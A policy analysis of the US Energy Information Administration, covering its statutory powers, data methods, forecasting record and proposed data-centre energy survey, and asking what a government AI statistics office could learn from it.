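The Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act followed in June 1974. It dealt largely with replacing oil with coal in power stations, but it also defined the "energy information" that the government could demand. The definition covers reserves, production and consumption, as well as prices, costs, capital investment, assets and corporate structure. The act repeated several of the earlier powers and spelled out how to enforce them. Under what is now *15 USC 796*, the attorney general asks the court for an order, so EIA depends on the Justice Department in a serious dispute. The act also let companies request confidentiality for information they could show was proprietary.

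Companies now had to answer, but the agency asking the questions also controlled fuel prices and allocated supplies. Congress had told it to prevent "unreasonable profits" as well. An agency with those duties has an interest in what the figures show, and members of Congress still worried about the objectivity of its data.

The Energy Conservation and Production Act of August 1976 set up a separate data office within the Federal Energy Administration, under a director with professional experience of such work. The director could publish statistical and forecasting reports without any other federal official's approval of their substance. EIA's content independence comes from this rule. It covers EIA's forecasts, whose accuracy critics have often questioned, as well as its counts.

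The 1976 act also lets EIA see energy information held by any federal agency, unless a law forbids it or sharing would significantly impair the other agency's work. According to EIA's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, the agency now uses more than 60 sets of administrative data. For example, the Surface Transportation Board supplies figures on crude oil, ethanol and coal moved by rail, and Customs and Border Protection supplies weekly figures on petroleum exports. EIA can use such records without sending companies another questionnaire.

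The Department of Energy Organization Act of August 1977 created the Energy Department, with EIA inside it. EIA took over the data office's powers and protections, and Congress told it to collect a financial report from each major energy-producing company at least once a year. The act also let the administrator collect and analyse data without approval from anyone else in the department.

EIA's freedom to collect data is narrower than its freedom to publish it. No federal official can require EIA to get approval for the substance of a report, but its data collection is protected only from officials in the Energy Department. The Office of Management and Budget must still approve EIA's surveys every three years under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The White House could therefore, in principle, block a survey question it disliked without interfering with any of EIA's findings. Outside review also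 weakened in 1995, when, according to the U.S. Code, Congress repealed the requirement that GAO audit EIA's performance every year.

EIA's freedom to publish was useful in June 2008, when oil prices had recently doubled and EIA attributed the rise to market forces. At a Senate hearing, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Byron Dorgan, criticised EIA for not blaming speculation in futures markets. The senior Republican, Pete Domenici, agreed with EIA. Senators could object, but the energy secretary had no legal power to make EIA change its analysis.

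### How EIA produces its weekly crude oil figure

Every week EIA publishes the amount of crude oil in commercial storage, one of its most closely watched figures. Before 1974 the government's weekly oil report used data from the American Petroleum Institute. In January 1974 the Federal Energy Office, the crisis agency's forerunner, announced that it would instead require weekly reports from all refiners, all pipeline companies and the major storage terminals. It planned at least a partial audit of every major refiner four times a year.

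Today the weekly figure for crude oil stocks comes mainly from two compulsory forms. Refineries use one to report the crude in their tanks, and pipeline companies, terminals and other holders use the other to report theirs. EIA sends the forms only to the largest companies. It ranks companies by size, using monthly surveys that cover the whole industry, and picks from the top until its sample accounts for about 90% of the total.

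Companies report what they held at 7 a.m. on Friday and have until 5 p.m. on Monday to send in the form. EIA checks each report and follows up on doubtful entries. If a company is late, EIA fills in a value based on that company's recent reports, with the latest weeks counting most. It then scales the sample up to the whole industry:

weekly total = sample's stocks this week × (industry's stocks in the latest monthly survey ÷ sample's stocks in that survey)

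Suppose that in the latest monthly survey the sampled companies held 360 million barrels and the whole industry held 400 million. If the same companies report 351 million barrels this week, the estimate is 351 × 400 ÷ 360, or 390 million.

This method assumes that small companies' inventories rise and fall in step with those of large ones. For oil the risk is tolerable, because the companies outside the sample hold only about a tenth of the total, and the next monthly survey shows how far off the estimate was. The monthly figures appear about two months after the month they cover, roughly the delay GAO complained about in 1974, but the government now has its own quick estimate in the meantime. GAO had suggested a similar compromise, in which officials would use urgent data immediately and verify it afterwards. EIA also has written standards for revisions, estimates and quality reviews, most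 of them dating from 2002, which make it harder to quietly adjust a method to suit the week's news.

EIA normally releases the stocks figure at 10:30 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday. The agency says the weekly report typically sets off trading that changes prices, so the rule against early access matters a great deal. The American Petroleum Institute still circulates its own weekly estimate, usually the evening before, but companies take part voluntarily.

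The published tables give totals for the country, for large regions and for Cushing, Oklahoma, the storage hub where the main American crude oil futures contract is settled. EIA does not apply disclosure suppression to these tables, meaning it does not withhold figures that could reveal one company's data, so a well-informed trader can sometimes estimate how much a particular company has in its tanks. EIA has been stricter with electricity. Its *Policy for Statistical Tables Based on Historical Electric Power Survey Information* (2003) provides for withholding sensitive entries if EIA collected the underlying data under a pledge of confidentiality. The stricter rule might leave very little to publish in a table covering about five frontier AI developers.

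EIA has also drafted some surveys before it needed them. A 2004 EIA list of forms includes a compulsory weekly coal report kept on standby, with the number of respondents to be decided when it was used. An AI office that had to wait six to nine months for clearance of each new survey could also prepare standby forms and get them cleared in advance.

### Sharing company data with law enforcers

Under the 1974 act, other federal agencies can obtain the individual company reports behind the weekly crude figure and use them to enforce the law. Congress provided that even trade secrets "shall be disclosed" to these agencies on request for official use, in a manner designed to keep them confidential. Congressional committees can also request this information, and courts can order its release.

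This was close to what GAO wanted. Agencies had refused to show GAO the oil companies' data, and in 1969 one such refusal forced it to suspend a review of offshore leasing. Hughes told the Senate that people had overused the terms "confidential" and "proprietary" for energy information and that the government should keep as little of it confidential as possible.

EIA ordered 27 large energy companies to complete a form covering their finances and operations in 1977 and 1978, and eight of them sued. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, a federal judge in Delaware, Stapleton (1979), held that the Energy Department could lawfully give the data to any federal agency with a legitimate need for it. An appeals court upheld the decision.

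In March 1981 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*. Justice Lewis Powell dissented and described the burden on the companies, which had to respond to 7,200 separate requests about virtually every aspect of their finances. The department gave their answers to antitrust enforcement offices that asked for them.

The *Shell* ruling allowed the government to share the data. Ten years later, on 20 March 1991, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the 1974 act required EIA to give company-specific data to the Justice Department or any other federal agency that requested it for official use. Official use may include enforcing federal law, as EIA explains in a notice about its electricity surveys, so a company completing an EIA form had to assume that an antitrust lawyer might read it.

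EIA could not fix this just by promising confidentiality. The Justice Department's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) restated the principle that federal agencies may exchange commercial information for legitimate government purposes unless a statute explicitly restricts it. CIPSEA, the statistical confidentiality law of 2002, added such a restriction. If EIA collects a company's data under a CIPSEA pledge, government antitrust lawyers cannot obtain it without the company's consent.

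But EIA has used the pledge sparingly. Its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) lists only 11 surveys under the pledge in 2018, while the American Statistical Association counted 60 active EIA surveys in 2024. The petroleum office's three entries were an inactive survey identifying sellers of petroleum products and two surveys of gasoline and diesel prices. The list did not include the weekly crude stocks forms.

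Wider use of the pledge would have a drawback, because law enforcers need data too. In 2001 EIA proposed to keep more power-plant data confidential, arguing that growing competition in wholesale electricity had made the data commercially sensitive. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, objected that more confidentiality could hamper law enforcers (FTC 2001). That November EIA adopted a procedure that treated all market participants alike. Under the freedom-of-information rules EIA had to apply, a company seeking confidentiality had to show that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm.

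The energy example shows that compulsory reporting can work without a strict separation between statistics and enforcement. Oil companies complete the weekly forms even though the government may use their answers against them. But these reports are easy to check, because an inspector can measure the oil in a tank, and a report of oil stocks seldom incriminates anyone on its own. An AI developer's account of how it trained its newest model would be harder to check and could be more incriminating.

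### The administrator's job, the budget and the staff

EIA's statutes give its administrator no removal protection. The president appoints the administrator with Senate confirmation and can dismiss them at any time, for any reason. Joseph DeCarolis left at the end of the Biden administration in January 2025. His successor, Tristan Abbey, took office on 25 September, so EIA had no confirmed head for about eight months.

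The statutes don't protect EIA's budget either. Its appropriation fell from about $247 million in fiscal 1980 to about $121 million in fiscal 1984, in 2020 dollars, according to Lawson and colleagues. Congress left the section of law that established EIA unchanged until 1986, as the legislative history in the U.S. Code's *Establishment of Department* shows, so EIA lost about half its funding with no change to its legal independence.

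The recent losses followed a different pattern. EIA's budget stayed level in cash terms while its staff shrank.

| Fiscal year | Total budget | Full-time posts | Salaries and benefits | Support services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $126.8 million | 359 | $54.3 million | $51.7 million |
| 2024 | $135 million | 371 | $73.4 million | $52.4 million |
| 2025 | $135 million | 353 | $71.8 million | $52.4 million |
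| 2026 (request) | $135 million | 246 | $64.8 million | $59.8 million |

The 2025 row shows the posts budgeted for that year, but many staff left during the year. By the end of the year, according to the American Statistical Association, EIA already had only about 246 staff, the number of posts in the 2026 request. The request moved the savings into support services, which include outside contractors. More than half of the money added to support services was for starting a new survey of energy use in commercial buildings, which EIA last conducted for 2018. Contractors can do much of the work on such a survey, but EIA still needs enough experienced staff to notice when the results look wrong.

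EIA published less in 2025 because of these losses and other decisions. It announced it would not publish that year's report on oil storage capacity, which helps readers of the weekly crude figure judge how full the tanks are. It was also likely to cancel the 2025 edition of its *International Energy Outlook* because of staff losses. It delayed the monthly report on solar panel shipments from March to May, then to July, and then removed it from the schedule.

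EIA also ended the annual solar report, explaining in an official notice that the data no longer justified the burden of collecting and publishing it. It delayed reports on uranium and natural gas storage too, which suggests that a staff shortage was at least part of the reason for the loss of the two solar reports, although that loss may look political under an administration with little enthusiasm for solar power. By 2024, budget constraints had already led EIA to suspend one petroleum report and reduce the data it collected for another.

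Congress can protect a particular data series by requiring EIA to collect it. In 1992 Congress expanded the reporting requirements for renewable energy, vehicles and greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2005 it ordered a survey of the renewable fuel market. But EIA still needs money to carry out such mandates. The American Statistical Association found that when the 2021 infrastructure law required new data products from EIA, Congress provided no corresponding funds.

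## The Energy Information Administration's projections and their record

EIA publishes two regular outlooks for US energy. The monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* covers the next one to two years, and EIA calls it a forecast, meaning a best guess about what will happen. The *Annual Energy Outlook* covers the next 25 to 30 years, and EIA calls it a projection, meaning an estimate of what would follow from stated assumptions.

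Critics have said for years that the annual outlook underestimates new energy sources, especially wind and solar power. EIA usually replies that a projection based on current law is not a forecast and shouldn't be judged as one. That reply is fairly convincing for wind, but much less so for solar power and shale gas, where EIA also misjudged costs and technology.

### How EIA produces the outlooks

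The short-term outlook comes from more than 2,000 equations based on past relationships, such as the one between temperature and how much gas people burn for heating. EIA updates the outlook every month, so it can respond quickly to events. Lawson and colleagues note that EIA published its first analysis of the coronavirus pandemic's effects on energy in the March 2020 edition.

For the annual outlook, EIA has used the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS) since 1994. NEMS is a set of linked programs, or modules, each covering one part of the energy system, such as oil and gas production or household demand. For EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the process went roughly like this:

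1. EIA bought an economic forecast from a private company, S&P Global Market Intelligence, and added a starting path for world oil prices.
2. It entered the laws and regulations in force in December 2025, along with assumptions about technology costs and about how much oil and gas is in the ground.
3. The demand modules estimated how much of each fuel homes, businesses, factories and vehicles would use at given prices.
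4. The supply modules estimated how much fuel producers would sell at those prices, and the electricity module worked out which power plants companies would build, run and close.
5. The modules exchanged results repeatedly until prices and quantities barely changed. In 2019 a complete run took 12 to 18 hours.
6. EIA fed the energy results back into the economic model and repeated the process until both models settled.
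7. It ran everything again under different assumptions, such as cheaper renewable energy or faster economic growth.

NEMS solves for the prices and quantities at which the supply of each fuel matches demand. In the model, an oil field stops producing when it is no longer profitable, and a power plant that exceeds an emissions limit has to stop even if it is profitable.

The main run, long known as the reference case, assumes that current laws stay as they are and that temporary ones expire on schedule. EIA (2016) explains that this gives policymakers a fixed point for comparison. If a senator asks what extending a tax credit would do, EIA can run the model with and without the extension. A baseline that assumed the extension would hide its effect. The rule also means EIA doesn't have to predict how Congress will vote, which would be awkward for a neutral agency.

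But the choice of laws can change the projections a great deal. The 2026 baseline keeps the vehicle emission standards that the government adopted in 2024. In the cases with those standards, battery-electric vehicles make up about 40–46% of cars and other light vehicles on the road in 2050. Without the standards, the share is about 18%. EIA now calls the reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warns readers not to treat it as the most likely case.

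### What EIA's error reviews found

EIA periodically compares its old projections with what happened. For each year, it takes the reference-case figure from every past edition and calculates how far off it was:

error = |projected value − actual value| ÷ actual value × 100%

It then averages the errors. If the actual value was 10 and three editions projected 11, 12 and 13, the errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average is 20%. The table gives some results from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022).

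| Quantity | Years compared | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 1994–2021 | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Natural gas output | 1994–2021 | 11.3% | 39.4% |
| Crude oil output | 1994–2021 | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Crude oil price, after inflation | 1994–2021 | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Nuclear generation | 2006–2021 | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Wind generation | 2006–2021 | 29.4% | 16.2% |
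| Solar generation | 2006–2021 | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Coal-fired generation | 2006–2021 | 48.8% | 97.8% |

EIA's projections were most accurate for quantities that change slowly. Total energy consumption is fairly predictable because people keep cars, appliances and industrial machinery for years. Oil prices are much harder to predict, and errors in projecting them affect other parts of the projection.

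The record got worse when American oil and gas production rose sharply. An earlier edition of EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review*, which covered projections up to 2011, found an average error of only 6.2% for crude oil output, about a third of the later figure. Part of the increase probably comes from the greater number of long-range projections that could be checked by 2022, since projections further ahead usually have larger errors. But EIA also failed to foresee that the United States would become a net exporter of petroleum, as it did in late 2019. The reference cases EIA published from 1998 to 2018 showed the country as a net importer through 2020.

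The average error understates how badly EIA did on solar, because a projection can't be more than 100% too low. In 2007 EIA projected 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours of solar generation for 2021. Actual generation was 47 times that, but the error is only 97.9%. EIA's 2007 projection of coal-fired generation in 2020 was about three times the actual figure, an error of 222%.

EIA also publishes the standard deviation of its errors, which measures how much they differ from one another and can be small even when the projections are far off. For solar projections 14 years out, it is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Only two editions were old enough to count, and their projections were 97.4% and 97.2% too low. The errors barely differed because both projections had missed almost all of the growth.

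In the review, EIA mistakenly wrote that its projections of gas-fired generation had been too high on average. Its tables show that more than nine in ten were too low, and anyone can catch the mistake because EIA published the tables.

### One solar projection compared with the outcome

In its 2011 outlook, EIA projected that the United States would generate 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours of solar electricity in 2021. It generated 163.7 billion. The error was (17.5 − 163.7) ÷ 163.7, or −89.3%. Later editions came closer:

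| Edition | Solar generation projected for 2021 (billion kWh) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.5 | −97.9% |
| 2011 | 17.5 | −89.3% |
| 2015 | 52.4 | −68.0% |
| 2016 | 115.1 | −29.7% |
| 2018 | 159.0 | −2.9% |
| 2020 | 181.1 | +10.6% |

In the 2011 projection, solar generation rises to 16.9 billion kilowatt-hours in 2016 and then stays nearly flat for five years, mostly because a 30% federal tax credit for solar was due to expire at the end of 2016. Congress extended the credit in December 2015, and companies kept building solar capacity.

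But the extension cannot explain all of the error. In 2016, when the original credit would still have been in force without the extension, actual generation reached 54.9 billion kilowatt-hours, more than three times the projection. The projection was 38 billion kilowatt-hours too low that year, about a quarter of its shortfall in 2021.

The projection for 2021 more than doubled between the 2015 and 2016 editions. In the 2016 edition, EIA added the extended tax credit and also reported lower capital costs for wind and solar. Because both changes came at once, the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

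### How far the current-law reply goes

*Looking the wrong way* (Gilbert and Sovacool, 2016) examined twelve years of EIA's renewable energy projections and found that most were consistently too low in the medium and long term. Senator Martin Heinrich said at a 2017 hearing that EIA had "spectacularly" underestimated both clean energy and gas. Linda Capuano, the nominee to lead EIA, replied that the agency was always reviewing its assumptions, but she did not agree that it was biased.

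Some of the projections look absurd if their policy assumptions are ignored. EIA projected that the United States would add about 6.5 gigawatts of wind capacity over the whole period from 2017 to 2030, assuming that the tax credit for wind would be gone. A 2015 critique reported by Green Building Advisor pointed out that the country had been adding about that much every year. A Council on Foreign Relations article defending EIA noted that new wind installations had dropped close to zero whenever the credit lapsed.

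EIA's best evidence also concerns wind. In December 2008 it projected 44 gigawatts of wind capacity for 2014, but the actual figure was 66. Two months after the projection, Congress passed a stimulus law that extended the tax credit for wind power. When EIA reran its model with the new law in April 2009, it projected 66 gigawatts, almost exactly the actual figure.

Policy does not fully explain EIA's errors, because EIA projected solar less accurately than wind even while the solar tax credit was in force. The 2010 edition's projection for 2014 was 8.5% too high for wind generation and 55.8% too low for solar. Poor data on small solar systems before 2014 accounts for some of the solar error. But the 2015 edition started from the correct 2014 figure, and its solar projection for 2016 was still 21% too low, with the tax credit in force throughout.

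The cost of solar panels is the most likely explanation for much of this. EIA acknowledged in 2016 that, like many others, it had not anticipated the sharp fall in solar costs, though it maintained that policy mattered more. RMI, a clean-energy institute, complained that the costs EIA assumed for 2022 looked like market data from 2015. Gilbert and Sovacool also listed cost projections as a possible cause, and particularly emphasized inaccurate modelling of state renewable energy mandates. Many of those mandates were already law, so EIA cannot excuse these inaccuracies by pointing to its promise to model current law.

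Shale gas is an even clearer case of a technology error. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the unexpected growth in gas output largely to longer horizontal wells, better hydraulic fracturing and higher recovery rates. In some years, output exceeded even EIA's high-supply case, which assumed faster progress than the reference case. Similarly, according to Boston University's *Signs of Hope*, US wind capacity in 2020 was 16 times what EIA had projected in its 2000 reference case and four times what it had projected even in its "high renewables" case.

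EIA tended to underestimate gas, oil, wind and solar, and it nearly always overestimated coal-fired generation, so its errors don't consistently favour fossil fuels or renewables. In all these cases, it projected an energy system too similar to the existing one.

EIA's short-term outlook, which the agency does call a forecast, can also miss fast growth. In January 2025 it expected 22 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2026 (pv magazine, 2025). A year later it expected 32.1 gigawatts (Turvill, 2026, *EIA Energy Outlook*). This is only one revision, but an increase of nearly half in a year is large for such a short-range forecast.

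Even where the current-law reply is right, it may not help the people who rely on the figures. Lawson and colleagues report that many users don't distinguish between projections and forecasts, and that some firms selling energy forecasts feed EIA's annual outlook into their own models. By law, the Environmental Protection Agency must use EIA's projections of fuel volumes in running a renewable fuel programme. If a baseline is the only official number, people will probably plan around it whether it is called a projection or a forecast.

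### What an AI office could copy

The latest *Annual Energy Outlook*, published on 8 April 2026, contains the baseline and ten other cases, which run to 2050. The next is due in 2027. The future of the *International Energy Outlook*, which covers the whole world, is less certain, since EIA was likely to cancel the 2025 edition. EIA still plans to link NEMS more closely to its international models over the next year, so it has not abandoned global modelling.

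An AI office could easily copy EIA's openness. EIA publishes the code for its NEMS model and describes the model's main inputs in reports such as *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). An AI office could publish its assumptions about growth in training compute, chip prices, and how quickly developers find more efficient methods. If a projection failed, outsiders could then see which assumption had been wrong.

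An AI office could also copy EIA's error reviews, but it would need to conduct them more often than EIA does now. EIA described the review as yearly in 2015, but by 2020 it came out every other year, and EIA has set no date for the next one. The latest review, published in March 2026, replaced the tables of percentage errors with charts and a discussion of trends. EIA did release a larger data file covering most of its cases since 2005, so outsiders can still calculate the errors. An AI office would do better to publish a table every year showing whether each projection was too high or too low, and by what multiple.

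EIA's National Energy Modeling System (NEMS) is a poor template for an AI office's model. NEMS works best when equipment lasts a long time and technology improves gradually. New vehicles stay on American roads for 18 to 28 years on average, while AI developers replace their best models within months. EIA says that NEMS is not optimised to project whether experimental technologies will become competitive, and such projections would be a large part of an AI office's work.

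Extending past trends, the obvious alternative to EIA's projections and the one Salvador and colleagues suggested for AI's electricity demand, can be unreliable, as EIA's own figures show. Solar generation grew by about 38% a year from 2006 to 2010. Extending that rate to 2021 gives about 122 billion kilowatt-hours, which is roughly a quarter below the actual figure but far closer than EIA's projection of 17.5 billion. Wind generation had grown by about 37% a year, and extending that rate gives about 3,100 billion kilowatt-hours in 2021, eight times the actual figure. EIA's 2011 projection for wind was much closer, though still 62% too low. An AI office would probably have to publish both kinds of estimate and track how accurate each is, since nobody could be sure in advance which one to trust.

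An agency can also use its past errors to decide how wide a range to publish. MIT reported that Joseph DeCarolis, EIA's previous administrator, described ranges built from the agency's own record, one covering half of its historical errors and another covering 95%. He acknowledged that past errors may not apply to the future. A new AI office would also have no past errors to use. It could start with wide scenarios, but these can be hard to plan around. For example, the outlook from EIA (2023) projected anywhere from 532 to 1,399 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2050, depending on the case.

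EIA already has to make long-range assumptions about AI. In the 2026 baseline, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040. In the High Electricity Demand case, that growth continues to 2050 and data centres use electricity more intensively. Servers in data centres consume 818 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050 in this case, 84% more than in the baseline.

Yet none of the 11 cases has the US economy growing by more than 2.2% a year on average through 2050, because EIA can use only the three growth scenarios that S&P supplies. The outlook therefore includes a future with vast numbers of AI servers but none in which AI makes the economy grow much faster. EIA says it is developing the ability to model much higher and much lower growth.

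## The Energy Information Administration's survey of data centres

EIA is trying to use its powers from the 1970s to collect data on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. In November 2026 it proposed a yearly national survey of their energy use, and it plans to run the first one in 2027. As of early December 2026, the form still needed approval from the White House budget office, and EIA had not confirmed that companies would have to answer.

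For now, planners rely on estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity (cited in Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2026). The laboratory works from shipments of computer equipment and models how much electricity each device and its cooling would use. Its latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects a share of 11.8% in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

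Estimates of past use can also change a good deal. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) calculated that 403 of the largest sites used at least 2.1% of the country's electricity from May 2024 to April 2025 and caused more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. By November the Harvard-led study's figures had fallen to 1.8%, below the earlier minimum, and 25.7 million tonnes, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026).

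### From the announcement to the proposed form

EIA had tried to measure data centres before. As part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, it studied 50 data centres to see whether it could publish separate figures for them. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that publishing them would require a good list of the country's data centres and the industry's cooperation.

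On 4 December 2025, EIA's new administrator, Tristan Abbey, announced another attempt, promising "a number of surveys on data centers" but giving no details, according to Axios' *New energy analysis boss plans data center info harvest*. EIA had fewer staff by then, and Abbey was looking for overlapping reports to cut. Bikales (2025) reported in *EIA to launch minerals, data center surveys in modernization push* that Abbey also thought EIA had become less relevant by protecting its analytical independence. A data-centre survey was an obvious way to make the agency more relevant.

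The EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies on 25 March 2026 (EIA, 2026). It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in these places and asked each to report on at least one of those data centres. A company with many sites could answer for just one, so the pilots could test the questions but could not produce a reliable regional total. The journalist Laila Kearney reported that Abbey called the work "a data exploration exercise".

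EIA had reason to be careful after its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines, which are also a kind of data centre. It started that survey under emergency authority and stopped it after a legal challenge from the industry. The voluntary pilots gave companies much less to challenge, and EIA could start them quickly under a general plan for voluntary surveys that the budget office had already approved.

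Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Abbey on the day the pilots began, asking for mandatory annual reporting by data centres and other very large electricity users (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). Abbey replied on 9 April that EIA planned to develop a mandatory national survey after the pilots (EIA, 2026). The agency would first run a second round of pilots in at least three more states, with better questions, and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September.

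Abbey promised only to finish the pilots by 30 September and gave no date for the mandatory national survey. The senators' press release, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), could easily be read as promising that survey by the same date.

On 27 November, EIA published the first notice that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires. The notice describes an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the survey, or about 8.7 hours each. The combined cost would be about $1.16 million, which is small for an industry that builds billion-dollar sites.

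EIA did not list the questions in the notice or say whether companies would have to answer them. Voltgrid News also found no published results from the pilots. Without response rates, outsiders can't tell whether EIA has obtained the cooperation it lacked in 2018. The public comment period, which runs until 26 January 2027, is the industry's first formal opportunity to object to the national form.

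Congress may add a second source of data. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would require EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, on which electric utilities already report their sales and prices every year. The Senate had passed the act by 25 November, according to *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026), and Congress finished passing it on 1 December, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). If it becomes law, EIA could compare the electricity data centres report using with the amount utilities report selling them. The two figures would differ for a site that generates some of its own power, but a large unexplained gap would be worth investigating.

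### Do data centres count as "major energy consumption"?

The 1974 act lets EIA demand reports from anyone engaged in "major energy consumption". The senators argue that this covers data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, so EIA can compel their operators to report without a new law.

This is a strong argument, at least for the larger sites. The act also requires that the information be necessary or appropriate to EIA's work, which should be easy to show. In January 2026 EIA predicted the strongest four-year growth in US electricity demand since 2000 and named data centres as the main cause. EIA could hardly explain that growth properly without knowing how much electricity data centres use.

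The argument is weaker for small sites. The duty to report falls on each owner or operator, so the industry's 4.4% share of national electricity does not prove that any particular company is a major consumer. The sites Guidi and colleagues studied averaged 40 megawatts of capacity, while EIA's proposed threshold is one megawatt. Equipment that drew one megawatt all year would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 800 American homes. The passage the senators quote sets no minimum, so a small operator might persuade a court that EIA had set the threshold too low. EIA could then raise the threshold and would probably lose only a modest part of the total.

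Whether EIA uses this power matters more than the exact threshold. The 403 sites in the Harvard-led study used about 82 billion kilowatt-hours, nearly half of the Berkeley estimate for all data centres in 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ, but a few hundred sites account for much of the total. If one large operator declined to answer a voluntary survey, EIA would have to estimate a big part of the industry's use, and it is trying to stop relying on such estimates.

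The same power would be much less useful for other AI statistics. EIA can probably ask how much electricity a company used to train models, because that is energy consumption. It would struggle to justify asking how well the models performed or how many people used them.

### What EIA asks and what it would still not know

The pilots are the best guide to the national form. EIA asked each respondent only some of the questions, chosen to suit the site's location. The topics come from Abbey's letter and EIA's announcement.

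| Topic in the pilots | What the answers could show | What they would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity use | How much a site uses in a year | Hourly peaks and sudden swings |
| Energy sources and on-site generation | Power that a site produces for itself, which utility sales figures miss | Who pays for the grid upgrades a site needs |
| Type of data centre, year of construction and floor area | How new or large sites differ from others | How much of a mixed site's work is AI |
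| Cooling systems | Which methods operators use | Water use, unless EIA asks for it separately |
| Server metrics and power usage effectiveness | How much electricity goes to cooling and other overheads | How much useful computing the servers do |

Power usage effectiveness is the industry's standard measure of efficiency:

power usage effectiveness = total power used by the site ÷ power used by its computing equipment

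A site that uses 12 megawatts, of which 10 go to its computing equipment, scores 1.2. A perfect score is 1. But the score does not measure how efficient the equipment itself is. If the operator replaces old servers with new ones that do the same work on 8 megawatts, while cooling and other overheads stay at 2, the site's total use falls from 12 megawatts to 10, but its score worsens to 1.25.

Nothing on EIA's list separates AI from other computing. The senators asked for this split, and Maksimov wants still more detail. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper for the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a standard report that every data centre would have to file. The report would cover the topics in EIA's pilots, plus power-delivery equipment and server efficiency. AI data centres would also report the electricity used for training models separately from the electricity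 used for inference (running finished models for users).

Maksimov's main reason for separating training from inference is the strain on the electricity grid. During training, a site's demand can jump or drop in less than a second as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and saving their progress. Inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits. Grid operators who don't know which kind of work a site does may keep too little power in reserve, or waste money by keeping too much.

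An annual survey would help only a little with this problem, even if it included the split, because a yearly total doesn't show sudden swings. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations once caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power production urgently to prevent wider outages. Maksimov therefore also wants data centres to be subject to the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the stability of the grid. Their owners would then have to give grid operators technical models and real-time data. This requirement is closer to regulation than to statistics, and would probably prevent blackouts better than a survey.

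The split between training and inference would be the most useful part of the proposal for people who want to monitor AI itself, because it would show whether AI's growth came mostly from building new models or from wider use of existing ones. EIA would need to define the two categories carefully, however. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. During these attempts, the chips run the model as they do for a user, but the purpose is training, so one company could honestly report the work as training and another as inference.

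Companies' own disclosures would not fill the gap. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centres, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centres separately from the rest of the company. Published estimates of the electricity used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, because researchers assumed different models, chips and lengths of answer.

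Even with an exact figure for the electricity used in training, analysts could not calculate training compute without knowing how many operations the chips perform per unit of electricity and how fully the developer used them. Chips keep becoming more efficient, so training compute can rise much faster than electricity use.

### Public figures or confidential answers

The senators recommended that EIA publish the information it collects, and they want to use it to hold companies to their promises. On 4 March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative, promising to supply or buy the power their data centres need and to pay for the related grid upgrades. Checking such a pledge requires figures for named companies or sites, which a national total does not provide.

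EIA plans to publish only aggregate figures and to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. This would give data centres more protection than oil companies get for their weekly crude oil reports. EIA therefore could not hand over a company's answers to show that the company had broken its pledge.

There is a good case for publishing more. Contracts between data centres and utilities are often confidential, and the senators' office says that landowners and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A town deciding whether to accept a new site would learn little from a national average. Some of what companies might want to hide is also fairly easy to find, since Guidi and colleagues compiled details of 403 individual sites without legal power to demand them.

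A company that expects its rivals and critics to read its answers has a reason to report as little as it can. Few companies publish full figures for their data centres' electricity use, because they consider the details proprietary. A competitor could use precise annual figures to work out how fast a company was filling a new site with chips. Making the survey mandatory would not solve the problem, because EIA has few ways to check answers about what servers are doing. Maksimov accepts that confidentiality is a main obstacle and suggests that EIA anonymise and combine the data before publishing it. This works for national totals, but less well for a county with one enormous data centre.

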